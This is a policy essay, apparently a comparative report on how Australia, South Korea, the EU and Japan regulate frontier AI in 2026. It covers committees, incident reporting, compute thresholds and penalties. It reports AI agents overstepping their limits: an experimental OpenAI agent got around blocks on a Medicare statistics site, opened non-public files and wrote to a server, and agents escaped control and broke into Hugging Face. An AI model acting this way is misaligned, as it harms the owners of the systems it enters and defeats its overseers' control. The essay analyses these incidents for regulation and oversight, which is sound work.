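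The speech came a day before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion and two months before the government heard about its own, so neither incident can explain it. The new rules would cover data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creators whose work trains AI models. Albanese also warned against leaving national security to "foreign monopolies". These arguments were about sovereignty and fairness, but they meant that by the time the safety incidents became public, the government had already given up the idea that existing law was enough and had officials drafting new rules.

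On 20 August both Houses voted to create a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Coalition, the conservative opposition, proposed it, and the government agreed to support it. Opposition spokesmen Hastie, Duniam and Violi said in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI posed "moral, strategic and economic challenges". They wanted the committee to examine national security, productivity, living standards, data sovereignty and whether existing laws were adequate.

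The terms of reference covered 13 areas, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The lawyers expected copyright to be among the most contested, because AI companies that wanted to train models in Australia needed to know which material they could use. Neither their summary nor the Coalition's statement mentions loss of control, but both list national security and the adequacy of the law, so members could still ask about it.

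Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired the committee, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was her deputy. In the GetUp petition *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a campaigner complained that Labor and the Coalition dominated the committee, that the MP Kate Chaney was its only independent, and that the public had just 16 working days to make submissions. The campaigner inferred that the two parties had probably agreed on the findings already. A short deadline is weak evidence of that, but it favours companies and lobby groups with staff who can write a submission quickly. The government was hardly neutral either. On 31 August Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said he would travel to the United States partly to make Australia a second home for Anthropic.

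| | Senate committee | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | 26 March 2024 | 20 August 2026 |
| Chair and deputy | Labor and Greens | Labor and Liberal |
| Final report | November 2024 | November 2026 |
| Recommendations | 13 | More than 40 |
| Main proposals on safety | A law on high-risk uses of AI | A safety regulator and a dedicated parliamentary committee |
| Government's answer | 1 April 2026 | Regulator announced on 10 November 2026, before the final report |

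### The agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent had already broken into an Australian government system when Parliament created the committee, but OpenAI had not yet told anyone in the government. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) gives the fullest timeline.

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. On 18 June the model tried to get data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The site blocked its access. The model got around the blocks and opened both public and non-public files. According to Services Australia, which runs the site, the model also wrote files to an internal server.

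OpenAI said it used this model only for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. The company accepted that the model had taken unauthorised actions, and it found no evidence that medical records had been exposed. Albanese said officials did not believe the agent had reached personal information, though they were still investigating.

The damage was therefore slight compared with the Hugging Face break-in a month later. But the Medicare case is in one respect more worrying as evidence of how agents behave. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses, whereas the skin-medicine task did not call for breaking into anything. The June agent met a barrier while looking for a statistic and went around it. Malo Bourgon had described roughly this behaviour to Canadian MPs when he said that a capable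 system might resist obstacles whatever its goal.

The agent may have done little more than an ordinary program that collects data from websites. Such programs often try another address when the first one fails, and may get into a badly protected server that way. The public accounts do not describe the agent's method in enough detail to tell, and most of what is known about its task and safeguards comes from OpenAI.

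Both OpenAI and the government handled the breach poorly. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by writing to a public mailbox. Services Australia then took five days to report the message to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the agency that deals with such attacks. Albanese revealed the breach later that month while in New York for the UN General Assembly, as the Xinhua reporter 王 (2026) noted in *澳大利亚将对人工智能开发企业提出强制性安全要求*. OpenAI apologised, and the government ordered a rapid review of how it deals with AI-related cyber breaches.

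A duty to report would have helped here by giving OpenAI a specific office to contact and a deadline for doing so. The deadline needs careful wording, though. If it runs from when the company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents badly can go months without reporting and still comply with the law. If it runs from the incident itself, even a careful company may miss the deadline before it knows about the incident. A legislature could address this by adding a separate duty to monitor.

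### Four companies in Sydney

The committee held its first hearing in Sydney on 6 October, with witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, from the United States. Canadian MPs had struggled to get their own AI minister to attend. The Australian committee had the advantage of meeting weeks after an embarrassing breach, and at a time when some of the companies wanted favours from the government.

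Kwon repeated the company's apology, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). He said OpenAI had added monitoring that would let staff stop training if a model used the internet improperly. He also said OpenAI would support Australia if it made reporting similar incidents mandatory.

The new monitoring addresses the fault behind the Medicare breach, but it works only if it raises an alert in time, which did not happen at Hugging Face. Kwon risked little by supporting mandatory reporting, since by October the alternative would have been hard to defend. His support was still useful to legislators. British ministers had defended voluntary arrangements by pointing to the close collaboration they made possible, but now a company with a bad record on notification was saying it could accept a legal duty.

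Anthropic went further in its written submission. *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026), Jacob Shteyman's AAP report in The Queenslander, quotes the company as writing that capabilities were moving faster than "the technical work needed to keep models under control". Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down and governments, including Australia's, to impose safety obligations on AI companies. It also asked Australia to adopt frontier models more quickly for defence and national security, because hostile states and criminals were already using them. Finally, it asked for exemptions from copyright law, which it said prevented it from training models there.

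These requests can be reconciled, since a company can believe both that every developer should slow down and that democracies need good defences until they do. But the exemptions would help Anthropic whether or not anyone adopted the safety obligations, so legislators had good reason to consider the two separately. The national broadcaster, the ABC, rejected AI companies' related claim that making agreements with many rights holders was impractical, saying it managed a high volume of copyright contracts on a far smaller budget than theirs.

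Google and Microsoft warned that heavy regulation would deter investors from Australia and prevent a rise in productivity. Google argued that existing laws already covered AI and that each sector should manage its own rules, which was close to what the government had said in April. The company added that a country with unusual rules could be cut off from international standards, and that its firms could pay more to export and wait longer for new technology. Andrew McKellar, head of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, accepted that Australia should set standards but wanted them to follow an international approach.

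Google's warning is a reasonable objection to rules that would force a company to build a different product for 28 million people, but a much less convincing objection to incident reporting. OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in June without changing its products.

### Soft questions

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, thought the committee had let Kwon off lightly. In an opinion piece for the Guardian the next day, he called it "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions". A week later Darcie Newland published an opinion piece, *AI Select Committee*, on The Point, a website run by the Australia Institute think tank. Newland asked in its full title whether the inquiry was an exercise in scrutiny or a corporate sales pitch.

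Walsh testified on 21 October. According to Brookes's *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026), Duniam demanded to know why Walsh had not sent the committee the tough questions he thought it should have asked.

Duniam was partly right. Few parliamentarians can question a senior AI executive on technical matters without help, and experts help more by suggesting questions before a hearing than by criticising the committee afterwards. But preparing for a hearing is the committee's job, and the most important questions about the breach required no technical expertise. They included when OpenAI first learned of it, why the company wrote to a public mailbox, and how many other government systems its agents had tried to enter. The committee had three months to cover 13 subjects, which left little time to pursue these questions. That is a better argument for creating a permanent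 body than for blaming either man.

### The letter of 12 October

On the evening of 12 October, ahead of its final report, the committee sent Albanese a letter of more than six pages with advice, most of which needed no further hearings. In the letter, the committee used the Medicare breach to argue for stronger protection of Australian data, Xinhua reported.

The letter's most ambitious proposal was for the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. There was a partial precedent, since METR and Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Permanent experts could see much more than visitors who arrive after an accident, and they might have reported the June breach within days. But they would need the right to speak publicly as well as access. When METR later studied AI research at Anthropic,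 the company redacted parts of the published report. Another practical problem is that the companies do most of their important work in California, where Australian officials have no right to enter their offices.

The committee's second proposal had a clearer source of leverage. It would let companies train new models in Australia only if they gave the country's security agencies early access to those models. A company that accepted the condition would have a commercial reason to keep to it. But the condition would cover only companies that chose to train there, and Anthropic said copyright law was stopping it from doing so. The same letter asked the government to ensure that creators kept control of their work and were paid for it. "Australian copyright holders need to have control over how their material is used," Duniam told reporters. Members therefore hoped to use access to training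 as a bargaining tool while also making it more expensive, and though both aims may have been right, each makes the other harder to achieve.

The committee also asked for an immediate review of the protections on all the government's stores of data. This was probably more urgent than the proposal involving experts in Silicon Valley, since the government could begin it immediately without anyone's permission. Finally, the letter proposed an ongoing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and quickly review new regulation when necessary. Liam Byrne's committee in London announced a similar open-ended inquiry two days later.

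### Who had read the letter first

Pocock, who had taken part in the 2024 inquiry, accused the government of vetting the advice it was about to receive. He told AAP that the prime minister's office had checked a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. AAP saw the marked-up document, on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

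Pocock said he was increasingly concerned that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of providing genuine scrutiny. He also complained that the chair had had no time to consider changes. Briskey and Duniam replied that the committee was still working independently. Briskey praised the cooperation between government, opposition and crossbench, and said members had reached a consensus on the letter, though they did not all agree with the overall approach.

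The documents are strong evidence that the adviser saw a draft, but it is less clear that this changed anything. The public reports do not show which suggestions, if any, made it into the final text, and Duniam had no obvious reason to help a Labor prime minister look good. If the adviser mainly told the committee what the government could accept, the exchange may even have sped up the response.

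That would still be a problem. People read a committee's recommendations as an independent judgement of what the country needs, and a government can win credit for accepting them. If ministers have already approved the list, their quick acceptance is weaker evidence of Parliament's influence than it appears. The harder recommendations are also the most likely to disappear before publication, without anyone outside knowing. Briskey's language was close to the government's. On 6 October she said the question was "whether we shape it, or let it shape us", and Albanese used almost the same line when he announced his regulator five weeks later.

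### A regulator and eighteen recommendations

Albanese announced on 10 November that the government would legislate safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. Those that did not comply would face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, as Lexie White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

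In April the government was satisfied with existing laws and an institute that could not regulate. The phrase about every stage of development is the most important part of the new plan for catastrophic risk. If the final law keeps it, the duties will cover models that a company trains and tests but has not released, such as the Medicare agent.

The plan leaves the hardest drafting for later, which is to define a frontier company and decide what counts as operating in Australia. OpenAI sells to Australians and presumably qualifies. A Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model online but has no Australian customers may not qualify, even if thousands of Australians download the model. The government also preferred independent evaluation of models to the committee's idea of placing experts inside companies. An evaluator can find out what a model can do but is less likely to learn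 that an experimental version misbehaved, so the plan relies heavily on what companies report about themselves.

On the same day, the government published its rapid review of the breach and accepted all 18 recommendations. The third recommendation is only to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents, so the government could accept it and still decide against such reporting. EconoTimes pointed out that it creates no duty and sets no starting date. Albanese's separate promise of mandatory notification went further than the review.

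The reference to misaligned behaviour is still striking in a government document, given that the April response had not discussed loss of control. A duty to report such behaviour would also be difficult to write into law. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and see it often, so requiring them to report every instance would give the regulator too many reports to handle. If they had to report only serious instances, the company would decide what is serious. The regulator might do better to start with behaviour that affects systems outside the company, which is easier to identify and would have included both the Medicare and the Hugging Face incidents.

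The review also raised the possibility of criminal penalties, both for egregious breaches of regulation and through a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Existing hacking offences generally require a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, so they are hard to apply when a model breaks in by itself and its developers find out later. Under the new offence, prosecutors could act against a company that had not taken reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by its models. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024, under which a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent the crime. Courts have some idea of what good anti-bribery procedures look like, but would have much less guidance on procedures for AI agents.

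Several other recommendations addressed the government's own weaknesses. Agencies should train their staff in AI, strengthen their basic cyber defences and connect fewer systems to the internet. These steps would do the most to prevent another agent from entering a Medicare server, and would work equally well against a human attacker or a model from a company that ignores Australian law. The agencies that write national crisis plans must also examine how AI could affect the hazards in those plans and report by the end of 2026. In April the government had cited its crisis framework as its preparation for an AI emergency, but the new instruction suggests that officials had not yet worked out how AI would affect the individual plans.

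The review also urged the government to encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia. This could give the safety institute better access to expertise and models. It would also give ministers an investment to protect, and other parts of the government may ask a regulator that fines a company to be lenient.

### The final report and a 69-page dissent

The joint committee published its final report in late November, just before its 30 November deadline. It made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Members backed an AI safety regulator, noting that the prime minister had already announced one, and asked for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI's development. They also wanted companies to pay creators whose work trains their models or face penalties, and employers to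 consult workers before introducing AI.

The report supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, as long as companies met certain conditions. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that members also wanted to reserve some computing capacity for domestic use and to set national standards for how data centres affect energy, water and local communities. The committee evidently wanted to attract frontier training and then control it. Nobody on the government's side appears to have asked whether Australia should want frontier training at all if Anthropic was right that control was falling behind capabilities.

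Pocock rejected the bargain in a 69-page dissenting report. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, quotes his statement on the report at length. He accused the major parties of putting the interests of foreign AI companies ahead of Australians', not taking AI's risks seriously, and relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'". He called for a 5% levy on data centres' revenue, a pause on approving new data centres until strict rules were in place, and no changes to copyright law without the consent of most rights holders.

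His objection to leverage is serious. A country that hosts a company's data centres can threaten to withdraw permission, but the threat weakens once the buildings are up and local jobs depend on them. His remedies, as the article describes them, deal mostly with energy, housing, jobs and creators' income. A levy and a pause might slow the construction of data centres in Australia, but neither would have stopped an experimental agent in an American laboratory from opening files in Canberra. The duties that Albanese promised come closer to preventing such a breach, but the government has not yet introduced the bill that would create them.

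## South Korea: a law with safety duties for the largest models

South Korea already has the kind of law that Australia's government has promised and British ministers have put off. Since 22 January 2026, its AI Basic Act has required developers of the largest AI models to manage the models' risks and report to the government. But the duties may not yet apply to any model, and a company that defied the regulator would face a fine of about $20,000.

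### Nineteen bills and one vote

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting for it. This was a rare point of agreement, as the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol twelve days earlier for declaring martial law and impeached the acting president the day after the Act passed. The Act combined 19 bills that members had introduced since May, according to *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a briefing from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim.

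The Act combines many bills and has several purposes. Its first article mentions human rights, quality of life and national competitiveness, according to the translation by Georgetown University's technology policy centre (CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) summarised the Act under three headings: new institutions, support for industry, and trust in "high-impact" and generative AI. The summary did not mention the largest models.

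The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness. Only Article 32 deals specifically with the largest models. Counting articles is a crude measure, since one strong duty can matter more than many subsidies. But in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, written for a state research institute, Yang Seung-yeop (2025) also concluded that the Act combines Europe's concern for rights with America's concern for industry and leans towards industry.

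South Korea's provisions on catastrophic risk were therefore a small part of an industrial policy law, which probably made them easier to pass. A member who thought superintelligence was science fiction could still vote for the Act because of its support for data centres and its grants to start-ups. Canadian MPs spent several hearings on human extinction, but Canada still has no such law.

### Three categories of AI

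The Act regulates three categories of AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), published the day the Act took effect. One is high-impact AI, which could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas, including energy, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and school assessment. Companies that provide it must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users and keep people in charge of it. In January the ministry thought no service in the country was in this category yet, though fully autonomous vehicles might be later.

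Providers of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, must tell users they are dealing with AI and label its output. A realistic deepfake needs a label people can see or hear, but a hidden marker in the file is enough for most other content.

High-performance AI is the category that matters for catastrophic risk, because the law defines it mainly by the model and only partly by its use. Such a law can in principle apply before anyone has used the model, unlike the British approach of regulating most AI at the point of use.

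The Act does not ban any type of AI. It also exempts AI used for national defence and security, as Canada's lapsed bill would have done.

### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 covers AI systems that meet all three conditions in the government's enforcement decree, according to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. A system must have been trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. Only the first condition is numerical, and the other two leave the ministry plenty of room to decide that a model does not qualify.

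The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce its risks from development through operation. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results of both to the science minister. The Act does not require an outside body to test the model, so the minister receives mostly the company's own findings.

A ministerial notice is meant to fill in the details. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the first draft, from September 2025, gave companies three months to submit their results after confirming that a system was covered, one month after a major change or new risk, and seven days after a serious incident. The draft of August 2026 tightened the last deadline. A company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within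 seven days of that report, and explain the causes, the damage and its plans to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the draft's definition of an incident was too vague (BSA, 2026). This criticism of the wording is fair, since the definition covers any case where an AI failure actually infringes someone's basic rights, and the South Korean constitution protects a long list of them, from privacy to choice of occupation. BSA worried that companies would report trivial errors, or assess fewer risks so they would have less to report.

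BSA's proposed remedy would make the reporting duty too narrow. It wanted companies to report only specific, severe harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and only once they had confirmed it. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody and did little damage, so the company would probably not have had to report it. Six weeks after BSA filed its comments, an OpenAI executive told Australian legislators that the company would support a duty to report incidents like that one. A trade association does not speak for every member on every point, but when a company endorses incident reporting, legislators should ask which incidents it means.

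The draft also has a gap that BSA did not complain about, because an agent that deceived its overseers without harming anyone would not clearly count as an incident. Such deception is one of the most important warning signs of loss of control. California's frontier AI law, which BSA cites as a better model, covers some deception of this kind when it happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

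Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they meet any one of three thresholds listed by Cooley, an American law firm: total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily users in the country over the last three months of that year. The representative submits the company's safety results and answers the ministry's questions.

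It is less clear whether the duties reach a model that a company never sells. At a seminar in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won drew attention to the word "provide", which the Act uses to define the businesses it covers (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants might argue that it provides loans, not AI. Kang wanted the law to rule out this reading. A frontier developer could make a similar argument about an experimental model that it uses only internally, and OpenAI's incidents in 2026 involved such models.

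### Calculating training compute

Developers can measure training compute from the records of their hardware, or estimate it from the size of the model and its training data. The usual estimate is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

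Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just below South Korea's threshold. The same model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and training it on 20 trillion takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Example | Estimated compute | At least 10<sup>26</sup>? |
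|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, plus 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of further training | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters but only 50 billion active for each token, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

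The third example depends on the August draft, which counts all computing used in training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Companies may leave out computing that did not really improve the model's performance, but the draft gives no test for this. The last example reflects a common design in which each token passes through only part of the model, so most of the parameters are left out of the calculation.

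Counting fine-tuning creates its own problem. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another adds 10<sup>25</sup>. The second company would take on every duty in Article 32, including assessing risks from the original training, which it did not see, while the first would have none. BSA asked the ministry to make the second company responsible only for the risks it added, which seems right, though someone also needs to be responsible for the rest. Such cases should be rare, because 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a great deal of fine-tuning, equal to the EU's threshold for an entire model.

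### What a compute threshold misses

A model trained on 17 trillion tokens is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one trained on 16 trillion. Every numerical limit has this weakness, and people accept it in speed limits because a clear rule is easier to follow and enforce. The more serious objection is that the danger depends on what a model can do, and compute measures only what went into training it.

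Better training methods widen the difference every year. If they cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year, a mid-range estimate, then a developer who needs 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations this year will need only 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for an equally capable model next year. Only the first model would be above the threshold, though both could do the same harm. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

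Models can also become more capable after training. A model often solves harder problems when it has more time to reason, and developers can give it tools or run many copies at once, as OpenAI did in July. The computing that models use while running would not count towards the Korean threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds still have a good practical case. Compute is known before a model is trained, when its abilities can't yet be tested. Models this large are also so expensive to train that the threshold exempts almost every start-up and university without individual assessments. A regulator with few technical staff could use the threshold to decide where to look first.

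That supports using compute as a first filter, as the Korean decree roughly does. The decree's other two conditions may become more useful with time. Training compute has grown so quickly that fairly ordinary models could pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a few years, and the requirement of "most advanced" technology would then limit the duties to the leading ones.

However, the extra conditions can only take models out of the category. If a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations proved very good at helping people design pathogens, Article 32 would not apply, no matter how strong the evidence. The category of high-impact AI would be little help either, since it depends on listed uses such as hiring and transport. A better rule would combine a compute threshold with a power to designate any model that tests had shown to be dangerous. Baker Botts read the first draft of the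 rules as including a similar power. If that reading was correct, the ministry removed a valuable part of its own proposal.

### A category that may be empty

In January the ministry said it believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for high-performance AI. It does not appear to have named one since.

This is hard to reconcile with the international scientific assessment of February 2026, which concluded that the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The ministry probably either decided that the models above the line did not threaten broad and serious harm, or did not know how much compute they had used, since developers seldom publish the figure. Neither explanation is reassuring, because the first would mean that the ministry does not consider even the most capable systems in the world dangerous enough, and the second would mean that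 the threshold depends on companies volunteering the figure that makes them subject to the law. Either way, the January judgement has become harder to defend as developers have released more capable models.

The ministry has not yet had to enforce the duties. It announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not investigate or penalise companies, and it may extend the period depending on international standards and the market. It also runs a support desk that advises companies on whether the law covers them. In an August column, *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo reminded businesses that the duties still apply because the government had suspended only the sanctions. His advice has practical consequences for high-impact AI, the subject of his column, but the duties for the largest models have no practical effect until somebody accepts that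 a model is covered.

### A small fine and a larger power

Once the grace period ends, the minister will be able to investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,300. According to Shin & Kim, the only other grounds for a fine are failing to tell users that a service uses AI and failing to appoint a local representative. A company that never assessed the risks of its largest model could therefore be fined for it only after ignoring an order to correct the failure.

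The fine is trivial for the companies that train the largest models. Training a leading model costs about $500 million in computing, nearly 25,000 times the fine. By contrast, the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament would allow fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Officials say the light penalties are deliberate. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, described the Act as a foundation for further discussion and told reporters, "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect". The government prefers to correct companies before punishing them. This is reasonable for a small firm that mislabels a video, but less reasonable for the safety duties, which could only ever apply to some of the world's richest companies.

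A better reply is that a suspension order matters more than the fine. Cooley notes that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, a power British MPs have been asking for. A company that openly defied such an order would risk its business with Korean customers, especially the government. But the order would not stop a model from running in a laboratory in California.

Industry groups consider even this law too burdensome. In December 2025 BSA (2025) told the ministry that its earlier concerns remained unresolved and that companies needed more detailed guidance. In August 2026 it asked the ministry to postpone the notice on Article 32 until an expert group had finished reviewing the Act. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, Kim Sejin and Hodan Omaar (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, praised the Act's support for industry but argued that compute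 thresholds and similar reporting rules create paperwork without making companies truly accountable.

Their objection has some force, since Article 32 requires companies to describe their own safety work but doesn't assign anyone to check it. Independent tests would fix that but would increase the burden on companies. Officials have promised to help smaller firms with the cost of the law, but complaints about that cost concern the rules on labels and high-impact AI, since no small Korean company is close to 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

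### What the Assembly has done since

Members have changed the Act since passing it, mostly to promote AI. The amendment of 30 December 2025 reorganised the presidential council on AI strategy, encouraged public bodies to buy AI products and required the government to consult people who have difficulty using AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The amendment's last provisions took effect on 21 July. In October, 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that a further amendment requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data. Neither amendment changed the duties on the largest models.

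Some newer bills come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reported that members proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August. A bill from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. It could close the gap left by the compute threshold, because the government could act based on what a model can do.

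Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party introduced a bill on 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. Under it, companies would set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Most of the other bills concerned labels, training data, workers or children. In September Cha Ji-ho, of the same party, introduced a bill to give citizens a right to explanations and reviews of AI decisions in public services (김, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*).

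The Assembly's research service has also been studying agents. Jeong Jun-hwa, an analyst there, told the November seminar that the law should separate the actions an agent may take alone from those a person must approve beforehand, because a check afterwards may come too late. He wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also warned against adding rules merely because a problem seemed likely, and asked for an assessment of the rules' social and economic effects first. That is good advice for loan software, but such an assessment would be difficult for catastrophic risk, because the costs of a rule are easy to estimate and the harm it might prevent has never happened.

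The wider debate in South Korea starts from a fear of falling behind. When the heads of American AI companies called in September for slower development, 정 (2026) argued in the Electronic Times article *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* that the country should not slow down while it was chasing the United States and China, and should pursue "safe acceleration" instead. A country behind the frontier can reasonably invest in both capability and safety, but "safe acceleration" is no guide to what to do when the two conflict, which is the situation a safety law exists to handle.

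The presidential council adopted a similar position on 6 November. Members of the current Assembly had by then proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI, at nearly five times the previous Assembly's monthly rate. To bring some order, the council decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence, and should clarify companies' duties before adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The government would legislate quickly only where a danger to life, safety or basic rights had become real and existing law could not deal with it. Canada's senators had recommended the opposite approach, based on the precautionary principle.

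The council also set up a task force on superintelligence. Neither the British nor the Australian government has announced one. The task force has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI plan. Its published brief is to prepare the country for superintelligence and does not include deciding whether anyone should build it. By the time the task force finishes, the ministry may have been free to investigate companies under Article 32 for five months, unless it extends the grace period.

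## The European Union and Japan: binding duties and voluntary cooperation

The EU already has powers that British MPs have only asked for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and keep the model off the European market. The Commission's first big case concerns OpenAI's agents, which escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face a few weeks before these powers took effect. Japan's parliament, the Diet, instead passed an AI law without penalties in 2025.

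### How Parliament brought in general-purpose models

The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use. A system that screened job applicants would face strict rules, and a spam filter almost none. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which could do both jobs. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this omission hard to ignore. That December, national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, added general-purpose AI to their position but left most of the detail for the Commission to decide later.

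The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its text covered every "foundation model", roughly the large models behind products like ChatGPT. It would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts in doing so.

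In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace most of these rules with self-regulation by developers under codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France and Germany both had young AI companies they hoped would catch up with American companies. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the two sides reached a deal in December.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) credits Parliament and the Council jointly with the resulting chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament won legal duties backed by fines. In return, it accepted that the demanding duties would apply only to models with "systemic risk" and that a code of practice would spell them out. Exempting smaller models from these duties added little catastrophic risk, because they were the least likely to cause a catastrophe. Parliament also lost the compulsory role for independent experts, which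 mattered more because developers would mostly assess their own work, as they do under South Korea's law.

The EU's 27 countries have about 450 million people, so a company that withheld a model from all of them would give up far more customers than it would by leaving Canada or Australia. The Commission also enforces these rules itself, so a developer cannot pick the country with the most lenient regulator, as companies are often accused of doing under EU privacy law. But acting jointly takes longer. After proposing the rules, the Commission waited more than five years for the power to fine model developers, and in that time three large governments nearly removed the duties it now enforces.

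### Which models count, and what their developers must do

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take slightly less computation than the Korean threshold and nine times the European one. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

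The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which the Korean ministry cannot do. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel of outside scientists can prompt a designation by issuing an alert, if a simple majority of its members agree. The rules could therefore apply to a cheaply trained but dangerous model. They could also apply to an open-weight model, because the Act's exemptions for such models do not cover those with systemic risk. Enforcing the rules against a Chinese developer with no European revenue would be harder.

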